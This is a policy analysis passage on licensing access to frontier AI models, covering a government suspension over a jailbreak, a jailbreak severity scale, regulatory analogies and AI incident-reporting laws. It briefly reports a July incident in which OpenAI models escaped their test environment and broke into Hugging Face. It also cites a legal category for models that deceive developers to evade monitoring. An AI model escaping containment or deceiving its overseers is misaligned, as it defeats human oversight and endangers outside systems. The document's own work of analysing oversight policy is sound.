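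About 20 companies received a preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives said they sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it, but could not share how the White House was approving customers. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions.

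On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI, and the company released GPT-5.6 to the public two days later. A White House official disputed this account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. Yet OpenAI had said that it limited the launch at the government's request and that this was not how it preferred to release models.

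OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" after talking to officials, and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). He had a reason to be polite, since OpenAI will want to release more models. But if the changes were real, government testing improved a product before most people could use it. The company still objected to the process becoming the "long-term default" (Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026)).

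Conner thinks OpenAI complied because of what had happened to Anthropic. That may be part of the reason, but Axios' source says OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models.

The delay did much less harm than the suspension. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited preview, and nobody lost a tool they already depended on. Fable's users had three days to build it into their work before they lost access for 19 days.

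### Testing the two arguments

Officials issued a binding order about a day after Jassy's warning, which counts against the claim that governments are too slow to control access. They took 18 days to lift the order completely, partly because the letter set no conditions that Anthropic could meet and gave no date for a review.

Acting first can still be right when officials are uncertain and the harm may be permanent, so a suspension of two or three days might have been justified even if Anthropic was right about the flaw. But Anthropic would then have needed a prompt hearing where it could see the evidence and present its own tests. Instead, it had to negotiate with several officials, and its critics in the administration were among those trying to influence the outcome.

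The case for leaving decisions with developers is also weaker than it appears from Anthropic's technical argument. Anthropic had more information about its safeguards than anyone else, yet Amazon found a gap in them within two days of the launch. Anthropic then had to judge how serious its own failure was while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its judgement may well have been correct, but officials had no good reason to accept it without an independent check.

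CAISI could have provided that check. It had skilled staff, had apparently tested the model already, and could have examined whether other models produced the same results. Anthropic says it worked this out within hours of the order, which suggests that CAISI could have made a basic comparison quickly. The government had some of the expertise it needed, but no procedure required anyone to wait for CAISI's findings.

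Anthropic does not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe models. In its statement on the day of the order, it asked for a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* quotes a White House spokesman who defended the order as an attempt to "balance" innovation and national security. Dean Ball, who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, called the order arbitrary.

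Later tests partly support Anthropic. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in July the research organisation FAR.AI tried to break the safeguards of four models under identical conditions. It broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. FAR.AI tested Fable after Anthropic had added the new classifier, so the result doesn't settle how good the safeguards were in June. But it does show that acting against whichever model someone happens to report is a weak approach, because attackers can switch to one that is easier to break.

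One episode cannot prove that governments in general make poor gatekeepers. This administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and officials may hold secret evidence that would make the order look more reasonable. No one can tell whether the suspension prevented an attack. It is also unclear whether the order led to the improved classifier, because Amazon had already told Anthropic about the flaw and Anthropic might have fixed it anyway.

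### A common scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic concluded that governments and developers needed a shared measure of how bad a jailbreak is. In early July, it published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four points.

| What is scored | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
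| Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or public tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth: how many kinds of attack it works for | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation: how much effort a working attack takes | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
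| Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain it | It took months of specialist work and remains confidential | It is already public |

Adding up the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Assessors can raise the final level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they cannot lower it.

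Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw shortly before that would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would also score CJS-0, because older models could do the same things. Officials who believed the jailbreak unlocked dangerous capabilities would have scored it higher. Using the scale would have narrowed the disagreement to whether other available models could match the output, which CAISI could have tested.

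Measuring danger against existing tools makes each new jailbreak look less serious as more developers release models with weak safeguards, even though attackers are better equipped than before. The result also depends on who chooses the models for comparison. A developer would want to include every model that can match its own, while an agency might leave out those that few attackers can use.

CNAS proposed a similar assessment on 26 June but wanted CAISI and the NSA to run it. They would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other developers' models and advise on a response, from a simple repair to cutting off public access. This would specify who does the scoring, which a common scale leaves open.

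In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS, the standard method for scoring software vulnerabilities. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). Those criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four. The government's framework is still secret, so outsiders can't tell whether federal officials use anything similar.

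### What Anthropic promised the government

When the controls ended, Anthropic made four commitments to the US government, which built partly on nearly two years of joint testing:

- It will give designated government partners expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. They will be able to test the safeguards as well as the model, with Anthropic staff working alongside them.
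- It will notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the safeguards it builds in response. They will also see its threat reports before publication.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared but voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

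Anthropic also opened a channel through which anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may tell other affected developers about the jailbreak. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes the programme as unusually open, but notes that it pays nothing and does not cover jailbreaks for biological or chemical weapons.

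Early access would probably not have prevented the dispute in June, because the government had already helped test Fable before its release. Prompt notification might have done more, because officials could have heard about Amazon's finding from Anthropic, with evidence that other models could do the same, before they heard about it from Jassy. But Anthropic has promised to report only "significant" jailbreaks, and it considered this one minor.

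## How other licensing authorities cope with knowing less than the firms

Regulators in other fields have for decades relied on firms to judge what is worth reporting, as the US government now relies on Anthropic to judge which jailbreaks to report. Some have found ways to rely on firms less. The US aviation regulator has manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work, and the medicines regulator requires companies to show that their drugs are safe and effective. The nuclear regulator stations its own inspectors at every power plant, and the programme for dangerous pathogens checks each person seeking access against government records.

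### Aircraft: borrowing the manufacturer's engineers

An aircraft manufacturer's engineers spend years on a design and know it far better than any official could. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve each design but doesn't have the staff to check every calculation, so it lets large manufacturers set up units of employees who check the company's work on the FAA's behalf. The company still pays them. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reports that 1,500 Boeing employees were doing this under 47 FAA staff, of whom only 25 were engineers or technical project managers, or one for every 60 of those Boeing employees.

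The Boeing 737 MAX exposed the weakness of this arrangement. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down and could act on a reading from a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two airliners until the pilots lost control. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

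Boeing withheld worrying information about MCAS from the FAA. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot needed more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. He found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not share the test, and the law did not require it to. The Transportation Department's inspector general also found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents on changes to MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

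The employees who were supposed to represent the FAA did not close this gap. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS, the problems behind both crashes, but did not tell the FAA. In 2013 one had accepted Boeing's plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid stricter certification and extra pilot training.

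According to the Democratic-led House committee, FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own experts, who considered a design unsafe. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff from early 2020, 43% of those who answered thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% thought safety concerns would not be addressed. The Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee also found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

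The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in February 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The process had therefore allowed the FAA to approve an aircraft without fully understanding one of its critical systems.

Congress had changed those rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. If a system can take over a critical function without the pilot's command, the manufacturer must now disclose how it works and how it can fail. The FAA approves the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf. It must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical new feature.

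The Act also raised the fines for putting pressure on those employees. Boeing had settled two cases involving such pressure for $1.21 million, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. That sum was small for a company of Boeing's size. DOT OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021) reports that after the crashes Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in criminal penalties and compensation.

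The FAA has continued to delegate authority to Boeing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight, and that October DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) judged those processes ineffective. The FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years from June 2025. In September 2025 it also let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new aircraft, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing them in alternate weeks. The inspector general's website still lists two of the 14 recommendations from 2021 as open.

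Under a similar scheme for AI, employees of Anthropic or OpenAI would grant access licences on the government's behalf. They would need a direct line to an official, and protection from their managers when they used it. The law would have to specify in advance which kinds of test result a company must disclose, because a company allowed to omit whatever it considers minor could omit the equivalent of the ten-second test.

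The alternating weeks are worth copying. An agency could decide a random tenth of applications itself and compare its decisions with the company's. If the company admitted a far larger share of applicants than the agency did, the state would have some evidence of the company's bias, which it can now only guess at.

### Medicines: making the company prove its case

A drug company has data on every patient in its trials, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts with none. Since 1962, US law has required the company to supply substantial evidence, from well-controlled studies, that a new drug works. The FDA checks this evidence rather than running its own trials. Its reviewers receive data on individual patients and can rerun the company's analyses, and its inspectors visit trial sites.

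If the evidence falls short, the drug stays off the market. The company therefore loses out when the regulator knows too little, which gives it a strong reason to hand over its data. But it still chooses what its trials measure, and a trial of several thousand people can miss a rare side effect.

The FDA had too few reviewers to read all this evidence quickly. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay fees and the FDA commits to deadlines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The FDA now aims to review 90% of standard applications for new active ingredients within ten months of accepting them, and 90% of priority applications within six.

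A company pays the FDA more than $4 million to submit a new drug application that includes clinical data, though a small company can ask the agency to waive the fee for its first. The fee is due when the company applies, whether or not the FDA later approves the drug. The law also sets the total the FDA should collect each year, so one more approval brings it little or no extra money.

The FDA still depends heavily on the industry. Company fees pay for about two-thirds of its work on human drugs, and every five years it negotiates its deadlines with companies before Congress renews the law authorizing the fees. For the first ten years, the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval, so they sped up approvals without helping the agency notice its mistakes.

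It is harder to show that fees made the FDA lenient. GAO found that companies had withdrawn for safety reasons about 3.1% of the new drugs approved between 1985 and 1992 and about 3.5% of those approved between 1993 and 2000. The comparison covers only a few hundred drugs, so a difference that small could easily be chance.

The evidence against the FDA's review deadlines is stronger. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues showed in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) that approvals bunched just before the deadlines, and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems later. The FDA had disputed some of the data in an earlier version of this research. In 2003, Carpenter and a different group of colleagues found that approvals became faster because the FDA had more staff, and that it made little difference whether fees or taxes paid for the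 staff.

For AI, this approach would require a developer to prove its safeguards were good enough before putting a gated capability on general sale. CAISI could rerun the developer's tests, as FDA reviewers rerun analyses. Deadlines would still be necessary, but the authority should publish how often it later withdrew licences granted in the last few days before a deadline. If those licences were withdrawn more often than others, the authority would know it was rushing.

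### Nuclear power: inspectors who stay at the plant

The operator of a nuclear plant knows which pumps have been vibrating and which repairs it has postponed. An inspector who visits twice a year sees the plant after the operator has prepared for the visit. In the late 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at plants full time, and it expanded the scheme after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. For decades it has generally kept at least two inspectors at each site, or over a hundred across the more than 50 sites in operation.

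Federal rules require the operator to give these inspectors a free office and let them into the plant as quickly as its own employees. The operator may not warn its staff that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks it to. Inspectors can watch a shift change or a repair without an appointment, and over the years they learn what normal operation looks like. The NRC limits each inspector to seven years at one site, so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

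Nobody can say precisely how much safer resident inspectors make the plants, because every plant has them and there is no comparison group. Safety records have improved greatly since the 1980s, but operators also reformed their own practices in that period and set up an industry body to inspect one another's plants.

The best-known failure was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor found that leaking acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in its lid, leaving only about a centimetre of lining to hold back the cooling water. The damage had built up over several years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. The operator had given the NRC false information about its own checks, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

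The NRC's head office was also at fault. Its staff had drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of 2001 for an inspection, but the agency let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency did this in large part because it wanted to limit the operator's costs. Resident inspectors give a regulator better information, but they can't make their superiors act on it. CAISI's testers had the same problem in June 2026.

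Proposals to place government evaluators inside AI companies follow the nuclear example. The nuclear rules on inspectors' access would also work well at AI companies. An official at OpenAI would need to see classifier alerts at the same time as the company's own investigators, without having to request a selection of them. The cost would be modest because there are few frontier developers. Six inspectors at each of five companies would cost about $10.5 million a year at the $350,000 per employee that IFP assumes for CAISI.

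Seven years at one company may be too long for an AI inspector, who could come to share its engineers' views. Moving inspectors between developers every two years would reduce that risk and let them compare how different companies handle similar alerts. Developers would object that inspectors could carry trade secrets to a competitor, so the law would have to make that a crime.

### Dangerous pathogens: vetting each person

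The Federal Select Agent Program is the closest match to licensing AI users. It decides which US laboratories and individuals may handle organisms and toxins such as anthrax, Ebola and ricin. Congress created the present system in 2002, after letters containing anthrax killed five people and made 17 others ill. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it together.

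A laboratory knows its staff and their experiments better than any agency does, so the law divides the work between them. The laboratory registers, names an official responsible for compliance and states which employees have a legitimate need for access. The FBI checks those employees against government records, and the CDC or the Department of Agriculture then decides whether to grant access.

The FBI's analysts don't need to understand biology. They search criminal, immigration, military and mental health records as well as classified files, according to the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024). The law sets the grounds for refusal, which include a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, illegal drug use, and reasonable suspicion of working for a foreign power. Fixed grounds leave little room for favouritism,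 but they exclude some people who pose no danger. Someone who has used marijuana in the past year can fail the check even if they live in a state where it is legal.

| Select Agent Program | Figure |
|---|---|
| Registered laboratories and other organisations, end of 2024 | 230 |
| People with approved access, end of 2024 | 8,902 |
| Approvals in 2024, including renewals | 4,210 |
| People refused after an FBI check in 2024 | 18 |
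| Appeals in 2024 | 4, none successful |
| Inspections in 2024 | 196 |
| FBI checks from the start to July 2024 | 88,536, with 500 people refused |

Roughly one in 200 checks ends in refusal. Laboratories probably don't put forward people they expect to fail, so the check may deter more people than it catches. Federal Select Agent Program figures show that of the 18 people refused in 2024, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had criminal convictions, and none was refused on suspicion of terrorism.

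The anthrax letters may be an example of what a records check misses. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory, authorised to work with anthrax. He died before any trial, and some scientists doubt the conclusion. If the FBI was right, he kept his access for several years after the new checks began.

Supervision therefore continues after approval. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* explains that approval lasts at most three years and that the authorities can cancel it at any time. The FBI receives an automatic alert if an approved person is arrested. A laboratory that ends someone's access must report this immediately and give the reason. People who lose access can appeal within 180 days but stay barred until the appeal succeeds.

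Laboratories must also report every theft, loss or accidental release. In 2024 they reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases, none of which made anyone ill. The programme says that work in regulated laboratories has not killed any laboratory worker or made any member of the public ill since 2003. But in 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army laboratory had been sending live anthrax to other laboratories for about ten years, believing it was dead. Almost 200 laboratories had received it. The inspections had missed a serious failure, and luck may explain part of the good record.

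Early in the programme, in November 2003, the FBI had a backlog of 3,855 applications, according to DOJ OIG's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005). Only 11% of applications had arrived by the deadline, and 3,948 had missing or unusable data. The FBI had also cut the team from 18 people to nine just before the checks were due, which reduced its capacity from 1,200 checks a month to 500. The government gave some applicants provisional access so that research could continue. By June 2004 the FBI had reduced the backlog to 401 and was routinely finishing checks within 45 days.

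Registering a laboratory can take much longer. Of the 15 new applications under review in 2024, two dated from 2019, and the programme approved one of them during the year. Applicants may have caused some of the delay, since a laboratory has to pass an inspection and correct any faults before the programme registers it.

The programme also depends on Congress for its money. In 2024 it sent out all 197 of its inspection reports on time. In 2025 it sent out only 88% of 164 on time, and nearly all the late ones were due to limited operations in October and November, when federal funding had lapsed (Federal Select Agent Program's *Publication of the 2025 FSAP Inspection Report Processing Annual Summary*). A gatekeeper for AI would need funding that continued through a government shutdown, because attackers would remain active during one.

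Several of the programme's rules would suit AI access. Each approved person has a permanent number, and a second laboratory can add them to its own registration without a new FBI check. Under the same rule, a security tester approved to use Mythos could use OpenAI's cyber models without a second background check. A laboratory can also ask for a faster decision in a public health emergency.

In the early figures, each member of the FBI team at full strength completed about 67 checks a month, or roughly three per working day. As a rough estimate, a gatekeeper receiving 200 applications every working day would need about 63 people at that rate. It would receive as many applications in a month as the Select Agent Program approves in a year.

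### Why AI access is harder to license

These methods suit different parts of the licensing decision, and all of them would need changes.

| Method | Where it fits best | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Company employees who act for the regulator | Routine admission decisions | Direct contact with officials, and a random sample of cases that the agency decides itself |
| Proof supplied by the company | Threshold decisions | Tests that an agency can repeat within weeks |
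| Resident inspectors | Supervision | Rules on which private conversations they may read |
| Records checks on individuals | Admission to the higher tiers | Access to foreign records for users abroad |

AI products change much faster than the things these regulators license. Anthrax bacteria stay largely the same, and an airliner may fly for 30 years on a design that the FAA approved once. Even the FDA's faster approval time of 14 months is long enough for several AI models to be replaced, so an AI regulator has to require a short set of tests for each release instead of a single large file of evidence.

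The number of applicants may become a bigger problem than it is today. In April 2026 OpenAI was planning for thousands of verified individuals, close to the 8,902 people in the Select Agent Program. But by one industry estimate, more than five million people work in computer security worldwide. If 1% of them applied in a year, a gatekeeper would have more than 50,000 cases to review, about 12 times as many as the Select Agent Program approved in 2024.

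Many of those applicants would live outside the United States. The Select Agent Program requires applicants to be in the country, with legal status, before the FBI will check them. An AI gatekeeper that copied this rule would shut out foreign hospitals and banks, as the export controls did in June. Without the rule, it would need help from foreign police forces, and it would have little information about applicants from countries that refused to cooperate.

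The hardest difference to handle is that a government inspector at an AI developer would be reading private conversations, which may contain a client's secrets or a hospital's patient records. A nuclear inspector looks at a valve, and an FDA reviewer looks at patient data collected for the purpose, with names removed. Removing names from conversations would protect most users, but investigators often need to know who is asking. One workable rule would let inspectors read flagged conversations with names removed and require a documented reason, or a court order, before they could learn who the user was.

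AI also has one advantage for a regulator, which is that use is easier to record and access is easier to revoke. Eight of the nine losses that laboratories reported in 2024 were record-keeping problems, such as vials that someone had used or destroyed without updating the inventory. An AI developer can record every request automatically and cut off a user within minutes, whereas the CDC has to rely on a laboratory to retrieve the keys and change the locks. The advantage disappears under zero data retention, so a licence for a high-risk capability would have to rule that out.

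## What information duties can and cannot transfer

An information duty is a legal obligation on developers to give specified facts to a public body. Imposing one is cheaper for a government than stationing inspectors at a company to learn what it knows. California and the European Union already impose such duties on frontier developers, and New York will do so from January 2027. These duties mostly concern safety plans and serious incidents. None of them requires a developer to routinely report how many applicants it refused, accounts it banned or alerts its classifiers raised.

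### What the three laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. With each new model, they publish summaries of their risk assessments and any general restrictions on use. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

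A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the same office. If lives are in imminent danger, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of revenue at Anthropic's July rate.

New York copied much of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is stricter in several ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services must approve any change in the quarterly schedule. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers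 must also register every two years and share the office's costs, so the office won't depend on the state budget alone. Illinois has passed a frontier AI law too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025 but Meta did not, contains the details. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and, when a model goes on the EU market, a Model Report with detailed test results. As Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, the duty to report serious incidents applies even to models that the developer never releases.

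The Commission's powers to demand information and evaluate models have some limits. A request for information has to state its purpose and a deadline. The Commission can evaluate a model, which can include its source code, only if the answers it received were insufficient or a panel of independent scientists has warned of systemic risk.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
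| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate |
| Regular reports | Published framework and model reports; quarterly summary on internal use | The same, plus registration every two years | Framework and Model Report, with updates |
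| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What the laws have produced so far

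Outsiders can't yet tell how many incidents developers have reported to California, if any. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal but gives no counts. The office's first anonymised summary to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first summary is due a year later. No fine under the Californian or European rules seems to have become public.

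In July, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the most serious known incident of the year. California's SB 53 didn't apply, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 53 after vetoing a tougher bill, and state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both, calls that a mistake. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI also asked the state to amend the law and "expand safeguards".

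In September, Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, the state released its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims. The paper accepts that California still needs more capacity to evaluate models and enough information about serious incidents. (One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.) Kwon and Casper are less impressed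 with the checking, noting that both state laws ask for summaries of the internal-use assessments rather than the underlying data, and give officials no technical means of verifying them.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

The July break-in escaped SB 53 because the law defines a critical safety incident so narrowly, and New York uses the same definition. It covers four things:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury
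- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of Mythos, the theft would not be reportable unless someone was hurt. The European code, by contrast, treats a serious security breach as an incident in itself and requires a report within five days.

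The definition also leaves out much of what access licences are meant to prevent. A cyberattack counts towards a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal stole the hospital's login and directed the model in an attack that shut down a power grid, causing $2 billion in damage, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report because a human was in charge. Help with making biological or chemical weapons counts whether or not a human is in charge, but the law still requires a report only after the harm has happened.

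A licensing authority would mostly want to know about far more ordinary things than this, such as the hospital's refused application or the account a developer closed because it had already banned the holder.

| What a licensing authority needs to know | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do without its safeguards | Published summaries of risk assessments | Detailed results for models on the EU market |
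| New jailbreaks | Only as part of a critical safety incident | As part of a serious incident, or on request |
| Applicants refused, and why | Nothing | Nothing routine |
| Accounts banned and licences withdrawn | Nothing | Nothing routine |
| Classifier alerts and what followed | Nothing | Nothing routine |

The duties therefore help most with threshold decisions, although only the European version gives officials enough detail to question a developer's conclusions. The duties help little with admission or supervision. The AI Office could probably obtain some of the missing records by arguing that it needs them to check whether a developer manages systemic risk properly, but it would first have to know which records to ask for.

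The reporting duties may also not cover a new access tier. Both state laws require a new report for a new or "substantially modified" model, and each developer's own framework explains how it decides what counts as substantial. A developer that switches off two classifiers for a thousand new licence holders has changed what those people can do, but it could reasonably say that the model is the same.

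### The jurisdiction problem

A regulator normally establishes that a company falls under the law, then demands information, checks whether the company has complied and penalises it if not. Kwon and Casper (January 2026) found that this sequence fails for models that a company uses only internally. To show that such a model is covered, the regulator needs to know how much computing power went into it, what it can do and what the company uses it for. Only the company has those facts, and the regulator can't demand them until it has shown that the model is covered.

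Outsiders learn about a product on sale because customers complain about it and researchers test it, but they learn almost nothing about an internal model. Kwon and Casper's clearest example is a 2025 Senate bill that would let the Department of Energy request a covered developer's code, training data and model weights. This power is strong, but the department could use it only against developers it already knew about. A company could run a very capable internal system for years without outsiders noticing, unless an employee spoke up.

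The problem also affects released models. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Most of that year's models would therefore fall below the threshold in both state laws. Public estimates had typically been too high, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

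Both laws count later training as well as the original run, and so does Anthropic's figure, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A reply to the post suggests that Mythos and Fable may still have used more. Outsiders don't know whether they did. This matters because SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold. Anthropic may have reported on smaller models anyway. But for 11 months, anyone who relied on public estimates could have been wrong about which of its models the law covered, and they learned this from a company article.

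California's legislators foresaw some of this. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and it must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

Officials will at least learn from New York's register which large developers exist, though not what models they run internally. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the developer never gave notice, but it has to find out about the model first.

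The circular problem is simpler to avoid for gated access. A company that sells access to vetted users has to tell them it is available, and Anthropic and OpenAI both publish application forms. A law could therefore cover any company that offers selected customers a model with fewer safeguards against cyber or biological misuse than the public version has. Officials could check whether the law applied without knowing how much computing power the developer used to train the model. A company could still run an unannounced, invitation-only programme, but dozens of customers would know about it. The circular problem would remain for the threshold decision, which a developer makes while the model is still inside the company.

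### When silence gives a company away

A regulator sometimes doesn't need to impose an information duty, because a company's silence can be informative. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed how this works for a seller who can either prove a product's quality or say nothing.

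Suppose every developer has tested its safeguards and has a score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely. Officials who see no score from a company might assume it has an average one, 50. Every company with more than 50 then does better by publishing. Officials can work this out, so they now assume that a company that doesn't publish has between 0 and 50, or 25 on average. Companies with more than 25 then publish too, and the assumed score falls again. In the end, only a company with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing, so officials know every company's score without having required any of them to publish it.

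The argument requires the officials to know that each company has a score. Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), studied what happens when they don't. Let p be the chance that a company never ran the test, and put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. A company with score x is indifferent between publishing and silence when x equals the average score of all the silent companies, which include those that never ran the test and those hiding a score below x:

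x = [p/2 + (1 − p)x²/2] / [p + (1 − p)x]

The solution is x = √p/(1 + √p), where p is the share of companies that never ran the test and x is the score, as a fraction of the maximum, below which companies stay silent. If a quarter of companies never ran the test, x is one-third, so every company that scored below about 33 out of 100 stays silent. Half of the silent companies then have a bad score and the other half have no score, and officials can't tell them apart. Even if only 1% of companies had no score, those that scored below about 9 could still hide among them.

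Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have not published figures on how quickly they suspend users. They may be slow and unwilling to admit it, or they may never have worked out the figures in a form they could publish. A duty to measure the time as well as report it would rule out the second explanation.

The argument also fails if officials can't verify the score, because every company can then claim 100. Both state laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt those made in good faith and with reasonable grounds. The exemption is fair to companies that make honest mistakes, but it also makes careless optimism hard to punish. A more useful provision requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, so an investigator with the right powers could later check what they redacted.

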